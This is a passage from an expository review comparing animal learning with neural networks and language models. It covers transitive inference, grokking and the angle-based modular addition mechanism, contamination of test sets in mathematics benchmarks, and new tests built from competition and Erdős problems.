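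For five items and *α* = 0.15, the minimum-norm solution gives A to E ranks of 1.08, 0.46, 0, −0.46 and −1.08. The ranks of B and C differ by 0.46, and a correction of 0.54 raises the output to the required 1. The pair B and D has no correction, but their ranks differ by 0.92, so the network correctly chooses B. The ranks of A and D differ by 1.54, so the network also shows the distance effect. Like Wright's pigeons that pecked 10 times, the network gets its trained answers partly from something general and partly from memory of particular displays.

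This makes success on B and D less impressive than it seemed to Dusek and Eichenbaum. A system will pass if it represents the two items at least partly separately and its training favours small weights. The theory is a simplification, because the first layers of real networks also change in training. Even networks that pass perfectly may not be a good guide to people. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes one class of such networks that found an intuitive solution but did not behave like the people in a large experiment.

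Cheng and Lippl also studied an order with an exception. They used nine items in which each beats the next, except that the sixth also beats the fourth. The fourth, fifth and sixth form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ranks cannot express a loop, so the network has to memorise it. The theory predicts that memorising the loop distorts the ranks around it, lowering the items above the loop and raising those below. If the distortion is large enough, the network will wrongly rank the seventh item above the third.

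To test this, they gave extra training to four small language models, two from the Llama 3.2 family and two from Qwen3.5. The models learned which of two sports teams, or which of two poker hands, was likely to win. When the training pairs contained no exception, the models extended the order to untrained pairs. When the exception was included, they usually still did so for pairs on the same side of the loop, but were erratic on pairs that spanned it. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the models' final layer and increased the penalty for changing the weights, accuracy on the third and seventh items eventually fell below 50%, as the theory predicts. Accuracy that low shows a systematic mistake, as did the pigeons' low scores on the patterning problems.

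### Learning an order from a prompt

Cheng and Lippl's models learned the order in their weights. A transformer can also read the comparisons from its prompt, and may then treat them very differently. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of learning in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, using small transformers trained on orders of seven handwritten characters.

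In the first experiment, the characters kept the same order throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. Geerts and colleagues asked only about neighbouring characters during training. The trained network still did better than chance on pairs at every distance, and did better on pairs that were further apart.

In the second experiment, each prompt used a new order. It listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers, and the network then had to judge one of those pairs again. The network learned to do this very well, but showed no transitive inference on pairs such as B and D. Geerts and colleagues looked inside the network and found that it searched the prompt for the same pair and copied the answer that followed. This method gives no answer for a pair missing from the prompt. The network still did well on some untrained pairs that included an end character, because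 a character that appears with only one other must be at one end. An average over all untrained pairs might therefore have suggested that the network had partly learned the order.

The network learned to judge distant pairs from the prompt when Geerts and colleagues included such pairs in training. It also succeeded without training on ordered pairs if it had first learned to fit straight-line formulas to numbers in its prompt. That earlier training presumably encouraged it to give each item a position on a scale. Chan and colleagues found a similar contrast between learning in weights and learning from prompts in their small transformers.

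Geerts and colleagues then tested seven existing language models with comparisons in words. Some comparisons agreed with common knowledge, such as a whale being larger than a dolphin and a dolphin larger than a goldfish, and others contradicted it. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so they could not write out any reasoning. They did better when the comparisons agreed with common knowledge. For all but the smallest model, suggesting that they imagine the items on a number line helped more than suggesting a circle, and this difference was larger when the comparisons contradicted common knowledge.

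### GPT-4o

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o to illustrate five principles they take from animal research. They gave it two versions of the task, one in words and one much closer to the animal experiments. In the version in words, they presented six comparisons among seven items and asked about every possible pair. Some prompts used the word "bigger" and others the symbol ">". The items were animals in their true order of size, animals in the reverse order, or random strings of characters.

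The other version gave no comparisons. The researchers chose seven words with no natural order and showed GPT-4o two neighbouring words at a time. It picked one and learned whether it was correct. Each of the six pairs came up 10 times, though GPT-4o needed only three to five trials to learn a pair. It then had to choose between words that it had not seen together. The version of *Position* that went out for peer review gives these results:

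| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple questions (A or C, B or D) | 100% |
| Seven animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Seven words, order learned from feedback | 40% |

GPT-4o scored 92% on random strings, so it could work out an order without already knowing anything about the items. It therefore probably scored lower on reversed animals because its knowledge of their real sizes interfered. Jensen's monkeys had a comparable problem, slowing down when the rewards contradicted the order.

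Rane and colleagues interpret the 40%, which is close to chance, as evidence that GPT-4o lacks a general ability to make transitive inferences. That figure is uncertain, though. They ran the feedback task 10 times, with a different arrangement of the words each time, but do not say how many test questions each run contained. If there was only one per run, 40% means four correct answers out of 10, and a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score that low or lower about one time in 20. More questions per run would make the estimate more reliable, but answers from the same run are not independent, because they all depend on how well the model handled the same arrangement of words. The standard deviation of 0.50 doesn't resolve the uncertainty, since single right-or-wrong answers would give about the same figure at any accuracy near 50%.

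The paper is also unclear about which pairs of words were tested. It says that the test left out the words at the ends, but it reports results for words up to six places apart, and in a series of seven only the first and last words are that far apart. If the test did include end words, GPT-4o's failure would be worse, because it missed answers that it could have got from its record of feedback alone.

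But GPT-4o may have failed because of how it treated the task, not because it lacked the ability. Unlike "bigger", "correct" does not imply an order. The feedback did not rule out that the seven words worked like rock-paper-scissors, in which case a question about B and D would have no answer. Geerts's transformers also learned to answer such pairs by copying unless something in their training favoured an order. GPT-4o's training is far more varied, so it may not have been copying, but copying would explain both its quick learning and its score at chance.

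Pigeons get no hint about the order either, and they choose B. However, von Fersen's birds had about 5,000 trials, compared with 60 for GPT-4o. Training also changes a pigeon's brain, whereas GPT-4o's weights stayed fixed. Cheng and Lippl's extra training is closer to the pigeons' experience in this respect, and it produced transitive choices in much smaller models.

The experiment also tested only one model, which has since been superseded. A newer model might list the pairs it had learned and arrange the words in order before answering, which would be closer to literal inference than anything the pigeons seem to do. Neither of the other experiments with language models tests this. Geerts and colleagues stated the comparisons in words and allowed only one-word answers, and Cheng and Lippl changed the models' weights.

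## A network that first memorises and then computes modular addition

Researchers have to use the choices a pigeon or GPT-4o makes to infer what it has learned. If a network is small and its task is simple, they can also examine its weights and work out how it gets its answers. One task they have studied closely this way is modular addition, the kind people do on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and the count starts again after 12. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

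The addition table for this modulus has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Experimenters train a network on some entries and hold out the rest for testing.

### Late success on held-out entries

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on parts of tables for addition, subtraction, division and several other operations, mostly with a modulus of 97. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so a network could learn about a number only from the table entries that contained it.

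In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network trained on half of the division table. It was almost perfect on the trained entries within 1,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only after nearly a million. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

After 10,000 steps, the network had memorised the table, but it generalised only later, after further training on the same examples. A failed transfer test therefore shows what a system has learned so far, and further training may change the result even without new examples.

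A network that memorises its training examples does not always go on to generalise. On one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. They memorised the entries much as other networks memorise random labels. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a network that, after 1.5 million steps of training on arithmetic, scored about 98% on the kinds of sum it had trained on but 0% on a held-out combination of 5 and 7.

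### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, or about 3,830 sums. It learned these within about 1,400 epochs (passes through all the training sums), but it could do the held-out sums only after about 10,000 epochs. The researchers then found that it did the sums by turning numbers into angles.

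On a clock face, each hour is 30° further round, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is one full turn and 60° more, and 60° is 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and it combines two angles *x* and *y* using the identities

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

For 9 + 5, these give

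cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87,

which are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer. An answer at angle *z* scores cos(*x* + *y* − *z*), which is highest when *z* points in the same direction as the sum. On the clock, the answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

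With 113 numbers on one circle, the best answers would have almost equal scores. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn on the first circle and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37. The first circle gives 37 a score of 1 and 45 a score of 0.998, but the second gives 45 a score of −0.990. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

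Nanda and colleagues found these patterns throughout the network. In its middle layer, for example, a formula using a single circle's sines and cosines accounted for most of the activity of 433 of the 512 units. The patterns might still have been incidental, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation and measured how the network's loss changed. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and it falls as the network becomes more confident in the right answers.

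Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the five circles lowered the loss by 70%, so what remained of the other components was slightly harmful. The final layer reads ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Deleting these ten made the network do worse than one that gives all 113 answers the same probability. These tests are much stronger evidence that the network uses a particular method than accuracy on held-out sums, which any correct method would produce.

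Four more networks, started from different random weights, used the same method with three or four circles and other step sizes. However, *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites work showing that networks can solve a modular task by more than one mechanism, so other successful networks may not add this way.

### Measuring memory and computation separately

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles the finished network used, they could go back to copies saved during training and measure memory and computation separately. The restricted loss measured how well a copy could do by computing, with only the five circles kept in its output. For the excluded loss, they removed the five circles and tested the copy on the training sums to see how well it could do from memory. Removing a few circles should do little damage to memorised answers, because these also depend on many other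 components.

| Epochs | Whole network | Computation alone | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Learns the training sums, fails on held-out sums | Poor | Improves |
| 1,400–9,400 | No visible change | Begins to improve | Gets worse |
| 9,400–14,000 | Suddenly improves on held-out sums | Keeps improving | Levels off |

The network had therefore learned the computation before it did well on held-out sums, but until then the remains of its memorised answers interfered. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the network first memorises and then generalises in two stages.

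Blaisdell and Cook suspected that pigeons' memory of particular pictures may similarly hide how well they have learned the same/different rule. Nanda and colleagues could test for this in their network by removing what it had memorised, but researchers cannot remove a pigeon's memory of the pictures.

However, Nanda and colleagues could not have used their measures to predict when the network would start to generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network.

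### The cost of memorising

Nanda's training method included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network can then keep a large weight only if that weight reduces the loss enough to make up for the shrinking. In effect, training minimises

loss + (*α*/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where *α* sets the strength of the penalty.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this penalty eventually favours computing over memorising. Memorising requires larger weights for every extra training sum, while computing requires weights of the same size however many sums there are. Computing therefore needs smaller weights than memorising only when the number of training sums exceeds a critical value. Even then, the network memorises first and switches to computing later, because computing takes longer to learn.

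To check how large the weights must be for each method, the researchers trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much of the table that they relied almost entirely on the computation. As the number of training sums grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence in their answers, but the computing networks did not.

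The theory also predicted that a network could go back to memorising. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table and then continued training them on only part of it, with the answers unchanged. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from 100% to nearly zero. As the theory predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

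Near the critical training-set size, the two solutions are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums, at least six networks ended with middling accuracy on held-out sums, including one with 83%. The researchers suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training. The middling accuracy is partial transfer of the kind that troubled Katz and colleagues, and here it probably does come from a single network that partly computes and partly relies on memorised answers.

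Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the division network that generalised after nearly a million steps was trained without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that something else in training also favours solutions with small weights. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists several competing explanations, one of which concerns the size of the weights at the start. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) controlled that size to produce delayed generalisation with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic-like tasks. So networks can generalise without first going through a long period of memorising.

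### How much of the table, and how strong a penalty

Nanda's networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20% of the addition table modulo 113. They generalised late when trained on 30% to 50% of it, and without delay when trained on 60% or more. Power and colleagues measured the effect of small reductions near the lower limit, using a table for combining rearrangements of five objects. At around 25–30% of the table, training on one percentage point less raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%.

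A larger table seems to require more training sums but a smaller share of the table, so neither figure alone is enough to predict whether a network will generalise. For a modulus of 113, 3,830 sums were enough, but 20% of the table was too little. For a modulus of 401, networks that trained on 10% of the table, or about 16,000 sums, never generalised, while those that trained on 20% generalised immediately.

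Power and colleagues found that adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training. But *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that weight decay works only in a middle range. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a network with too little weight decay keeps memorising, and one with too much never forms the representation it needs.

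*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of weight decay and learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Depending on the combination, a network generalised, went on memorising, learned the training sums and then forgot them, or never learned them.

### Variety of tasks

The addition networks stored a single task in their weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to work out a new task from each prompt, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Every task was a formula that multiplied eight numbers by eight hidden coefficients and summed the products, with a little random noise. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples, and the network had to predict the result of each one from the examples before it.

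If training includes only a limited set of formulas, the best method for those formulas is to average them, giving the most weight to those that best fit the examples. This method does badly on a new formula. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the coefficients directly and works for any formula.

With up to about 64 training formulas, the network behaved like the first method and did poorly on new formulas. As the number rose, it behaved more like ridge regression. The researchers then gave networks more training examples without adding formulas. This generally made the networks worse on new formulas when the number of training formulas was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, but made them better when it was above.

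For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding layers to this network raised its threshold, perhaps because the deeper network could store more formulas. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold for the larger network but made its predictions less accurate.

These results resemble the same/different experiments, in which monkeys needed up to 128 pictures for full transfer and pigeons up to 256, and more practice with only eight did not help. But the numbers are not comparable, because a picture is one item in a task whose rule never changes, while each of Raventós's formulas is a separate task with its own right answers. Katz and colleagues also enlarged the sets for the same animals during training, whereas Raventós and colleagues trained a new network for each number of formulas. Researchers can measure the weights a network needs for memorising but have no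 such measure for a monkey, so it is still a guess that larger sets made memorising too demanding for the animals.

### New pairs of familiar numbers

Every held-out sum in these experiments is a new pair of familiar numbers. A network tested on 100 + 50 has already trained on many sums containing 100 and many containing 50. The test is therefore like Wright's untrained displays of the duck, apple and grapes, or showing B and D together for the first time, but it has no equivalent of Wright's new cartoons.

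If the experimenters added a symbol absent from training, the network would have no angle for it. A person who could add perfectly would also be unable to use the symbol without being told what number it stood for. Power and colleagues point out that addition with a modulus of 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers with a modulus of 97 are the same task apart from the names of the symbols. Nothing in the training data shows which of the two the network is doing.

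Nanda's network learned a position for each of 113 symbols and a procedure for combining any two positions. The procedure is a rule that covers every entry in the addition table. The positions are closer to item-specific learning, because the network had to learn each one from sums that included that symbol. High accuracy on held-out sums therefore shows that the network does more than recall trained pairs, but not that it could add numbers outside the table.

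### Memorising and generalising in language models

A language model is usually trained on most of its text only once, while Nanda's network was trained on the same sums thousands of times. This repetition affects whether a network memorises before it generalises. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new random sums at every step, it improved on training and test sums together. When they limited it to 700 sums, it memorised them first and generalised later.

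In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (September 2026) found the opposite order to Nanda's, with generalisation before memorisation. They trained small transformers on an invented language of 60 words, divided into six categories of ten. Each string had one word from each of categories A to E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or end. The training set contained one million of the two million possible strings. The researchers then tested the networks on combinations of A to E words that were missing from the training set, using only words the networks had already seen.

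A network that had learned the grammar perfectly but had memorised no particular strings would give each string the grammar allows a probability of 1 in 2 million, or 20.93 bits of information. A network that gave equal probability to all 60 words at every position would need 35.44 bits. Learning the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits per string, and any further saving on trained strings must come from memorising them.

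Early in training, the savings on trained and held-out strings rose together towards 14.51 bits. The smallest network stayed near that level for the whole million steps. In the largest network, the saving on trained strings rose above 14.51 bits, while held-out strings became less and less probable. This network learned the categories first, then lost some of its ability to generalise as it memorised the trained strings.

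The order probably differs for several reasons. The networks took about 7,800 steps to see every training string once, so memorising individual strings helped little at first. They also had no weight decay to remove memorised strings later. The researchers did not vary either condition, so their results do not show which mattered more. The results are evidence against the claim, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Morris and others, that language models start to generalise only once they have no room left to memorise.

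Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They compared ten copies of the model, saved at different points in training, on mathematics, programming, common-sense questions and specialist knowledge. Loss on some groups of training texts levelled off well before the model could answer related test questions. The delay varied between groups, so the whole model did not begin to generalise at once.

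Li and colleagues call a text "memorised" once its loss is low and stays low. But a model can also reach a low loss on a text because it has learned general patterns of language, and the researchers acknowledge that this happens with texts it has not yet seen. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so a jump in each group's accuracy was inevitable. Their evidence of a change inside the model is more interesting. OLMoE sends each text through a selection of smaller networks, and its routes for different texts became more alike even after the loss had levelled off. This suggests that the model was handling more texts by shared methods, but it does not show what those methods were, whereas Nanda and colleagues identified the method their model used for addition.

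Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sudden change in the addition networks depends on there being only two kinds of mechanism, but they expect large models to have many, which differ in efficiency and in how quickly the model learns them. A language model might therefore memorise some facts, compute some sums and use a mixture of both for others, all at the same point in training. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

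## Mathematics problems and language models whose training data are unknown

Nanda and colleagues knew which sums their network had trained on, so they could be sure that the others were new to it. Someone who tests a commercial language model usually cannot be sure which problems are new to it, because companies rarely publish their training data. Much of that data comes from the public internet, so it may include test items or close copies of them, a problem researchers call contamination. A model may then give trained responses on what looks like a transfer test.

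Much of the argument has been about mathematics, where answers are easy to mark. The best-known test of school mathematics, GSM8K, has about 8,500 word problems, including 1,319 set aside for testing. OpenAI released it in 2021, and anyone can download the test problems with their solutions. Companies often remove training texts that share long strings of words with a test, but this can miss a reworded copy or a web page that discusses the solution. Researchers can search for the documents behind an answer when a model's training data are public, but for most models they have to find problems that the model could not have seen.

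### How much contamination raises scores

Researchers have measured the effect of contamination by adding test items to the training data of their own models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, did this with MATH, whose test set contains 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained small language models on ordinary text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. Models trained with 10 copies or fewer scored hardly better than those trained without any. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

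The researchers then reworded the problems or changed only the numbers. Accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, however many copies of the original problems the models had trained on. Like the pigeons trained on masses, the models had memorised solutions to particular problems and learned nothing they could use on others.

But the models that had seen no copies solved almost none of the problems. The largest had 344 million weights, far too few for competition mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that contamination can produce a high score without any ability. It does not show how much contamination adds to the score of a model that can already solve some of the problems.

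Randomness in the output also disrupted memorised solutions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the user can set how randomly it chooses each one. With more randomness, the most contaminated models became up to 40 times less accurate, while the least contaminated lost about half their accuracy. Accuracy fell most on long solutions, probably because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution.

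The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up a large share, about 2%, of the roughly 7 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Llama 3, a much larger model from Meta, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and more than 200,000 copies would be needed to make up the same share. Far fewer might have the same effect in practice, because larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

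In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They inserted questions from tests of general knowledge and common sense into the training data, and decided at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The questions that appeared 0 times serve as a comparison. The models memorised inserted text less well when the same number of copies was spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and they could forget text that appeared only early in training. So even if a test question is in the training data, the model may not remember the answer.

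Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to detect contamination in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, without access to their training data. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. A web search found 13.8% of 513 questions online together with their answers. When the researchers reworded 100 other questions to describe the main subject indirectly, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points. They also hid a word of the question, or one of the wrong answers, and asked the models to fill it in. From the models' responses, they classed 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

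The 72.5% figure is almost certainly too high. Reddy M and Karmakar assume that a model without prior exposure would almost never guess the missing word, but someone who knows the subject can often complete a sentence without having seen it. The rewording results are also doubtful. The average drop is 7.0 points when calculated by model and 11.5 when calculated by subject, although both figures should describe the same answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, which may mean that the scoring program could not read its answers. In mathematics the average drop was about 5 points on roughly 17 questions, or less than one question per model. The audit provides good evidence that many test questions are online, but little evidence of how many the models have memorised.

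### New problems matched to an old test

The most direct remedy is to write new problems and compare scores on them with scores on the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The company Scale AI showed its annotators three GSM8K problems at a time and asked them to write new ones of similar difficulty without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem whose two answers differed. After further checks and a final selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems remained. The researchers called the set GSM1k and kept it private.

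The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. With more than 1,200 problems in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points. The gap appeared in almost every model of the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or none. In Katz and colleagues' terms, the leading models showed full transfer and the others showed partial transfer. Partial transfer was sometimes substantial. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more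 than half of the new problems, none of which it could have memorised.

The leading models may have done well because their makers had removed GSM8K from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

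Contamination was probably only one cause of the gaps. A model that has memorised a text should assign it a high probability, so the researchers compared each model's gap with the probability it gave to the GSM8K test problems. The rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps gave the problems a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models had almost no gap, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. A company can also fit its model to a test without training on the test itself, by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

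GSM1k was private and newly written, so a model could not do well on it by recalling answers. But the annotators imitated GSM8K so closely that people could not tell the two apart. Like the new tissue slides, GSM1k therefore does not meet the requirement for dissimilar items. A model might still recognise the type of problem, such as one about sharing sweets, and copy the steps that usually go with it.

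### Familiar problems with changes

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of copying by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times, which produced 50 tests of 100 problems each. They gave these tests to 25 models.

New names made little difference, but new numbers lowered the scores of most models. For 21 of the 25, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the new versions, which the researchers suggest may be due to contamination. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Scores also varied across the 50 tests, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues regard this variation as a sign that the models do not really reason, because the steps needed to solve a problem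 are the same in every version.

However, any solver that makes occasional mistakes will score differently on different tests. Suppose that a model answers each problem correctly with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically differ by about 18 points. The spread should be somewhat smaller here, because some templates are easy in every version and others hard. Gaps of 12 to 15 points are therefore about what ordinary slips would produce.

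The lower scores on changed problems are better evidence, but the 21 models' results are not independent. All the models answered the same 100 original problems, so if those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the replacements, most models would have done better on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues made this less likely by choosing replacement numbers from similar ranges and checking that models could still do the arithmetic, but a small drop is still weak evidence.

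The researchers also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so an hour costs $24. A third version also takes 25% off bills above $10, which brings the cost to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and the drops grew larger. The researchers say this fits with pattern matching, but a person who understood the problems would also make more mistakes on the longer ones.

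A more revealing test added irrelevant clauses to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. The models o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted five and answered 185. Clauses like this reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested, did significantly worse.

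As in the patterning experiments, resemblance and the rule lead to different answers here. School problems that mention a smaller group near the end often require subtraction, so a model that relies on resemblance should answer 185, as these models did. If their errors had been random, their wrong answers would probably have varied.

A pupil might also subtract the five, having learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. That pupil would have misunderstood the conventions of word problems, not arithmetic. To see whether models could learn to ignore irrelevant clauses, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved examples in the prompt, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution left out. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. A misunderstanding about conventions should have been easier to correct, at least in a person.

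All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Models that can solve difficult competition problems are unlikely to have much trouble with new numbers in a school problem. Irrelevant clauses might still mislead them, since competition problems seldom contain any.

A model could get a perfect score on the changed problems by memorising the steps for each of the 100 templates and putting in the new numbers. It would have learned more than the 100 original answers, but it might be unable to solve a problem that needed different steps.

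### Competition problems on their release

Mathematics competitions produce new problems every year, and their organisers try to make sure that no similar problem has appeared before. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe a project that tests models on these problems as soon as they come out. They argue that altered versions of old problems require the same reasoning as the originals, whereas new competition problems require new strategies.

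By late 2025 they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Four of the competitions, with 130 problems in total, ask only for a final answer. Each model tried every problem four times. GPT-5 had the highest average, 91.3%. On AIME, an American competition for school students, it scored 95.0%, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human entrants. On HMMT, another competition, it scored 88.3%, compared with 66.8% for the top 1% of entrants.

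However, GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after these four competitions, which took place between February and May. Balunovic and colleagues mark such cases on their leaderboard because the problems were already public when the model appeared. The training data may have ended before the competitions, but outsiders have to rely on the company's statement about this. The method fully protects against contamination only when the model was already available before the problems came out. The researchers report strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME problems, which had been online for longer.

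The tests are also short. AIME has 30 problems, so the score of a model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 5 points. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME and Grok 4 scored 90.8%, a difference of 5 answers out of 120. Several attempts at the same problem give less information than the same number of attempts at different problems.

A model may also reach a right answer by guessing or by trying many cases, so some of the competitions require full proofs, which human judges mark. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the best models scored slightly under 40%. The olympiad's problems are also harder than those in competitions that mark only final answers, so the lower scores do not show how many correct answers in those competitions came without a valid argument. In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USA Math Olympiad, which also requires proofs.

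A model that was available before the competition cannot have trained on the official problems or their solutions. But the problems may still be solvable with methods that appear in thousands of older ones, which is why human contestants prepare by working through past papers.

### Problems that nobody has solved

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that he considered important and difficult, and the research organisation Epoch AI made them into a test.

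Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models. Each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

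Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the set-up. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

| Problem | What it concerns | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 |
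| 548 | Trees contained in networks with enough links | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Astra had also disproved problem 1 in the original run. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they did not count this because it had cost $405, which was over the limit. Their program had allowed the overspending because it used another model's lower prices.

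Problem 1, from 1931, is the oldest of the five. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different total. Erdős thought that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists, because the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

Problem 126 concerns how many different primes must divide at least one of the sums when *n* different whole numbers are added in pairs. Erdős and Turán proved in the 1930s that this number grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √*n*.

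Astra may have had some idea how to solve the remaining 63 problems, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove an established result from scratch. Only the failures are hard to interpret for this reason, since a proof that passes the check is almost certainly correct.

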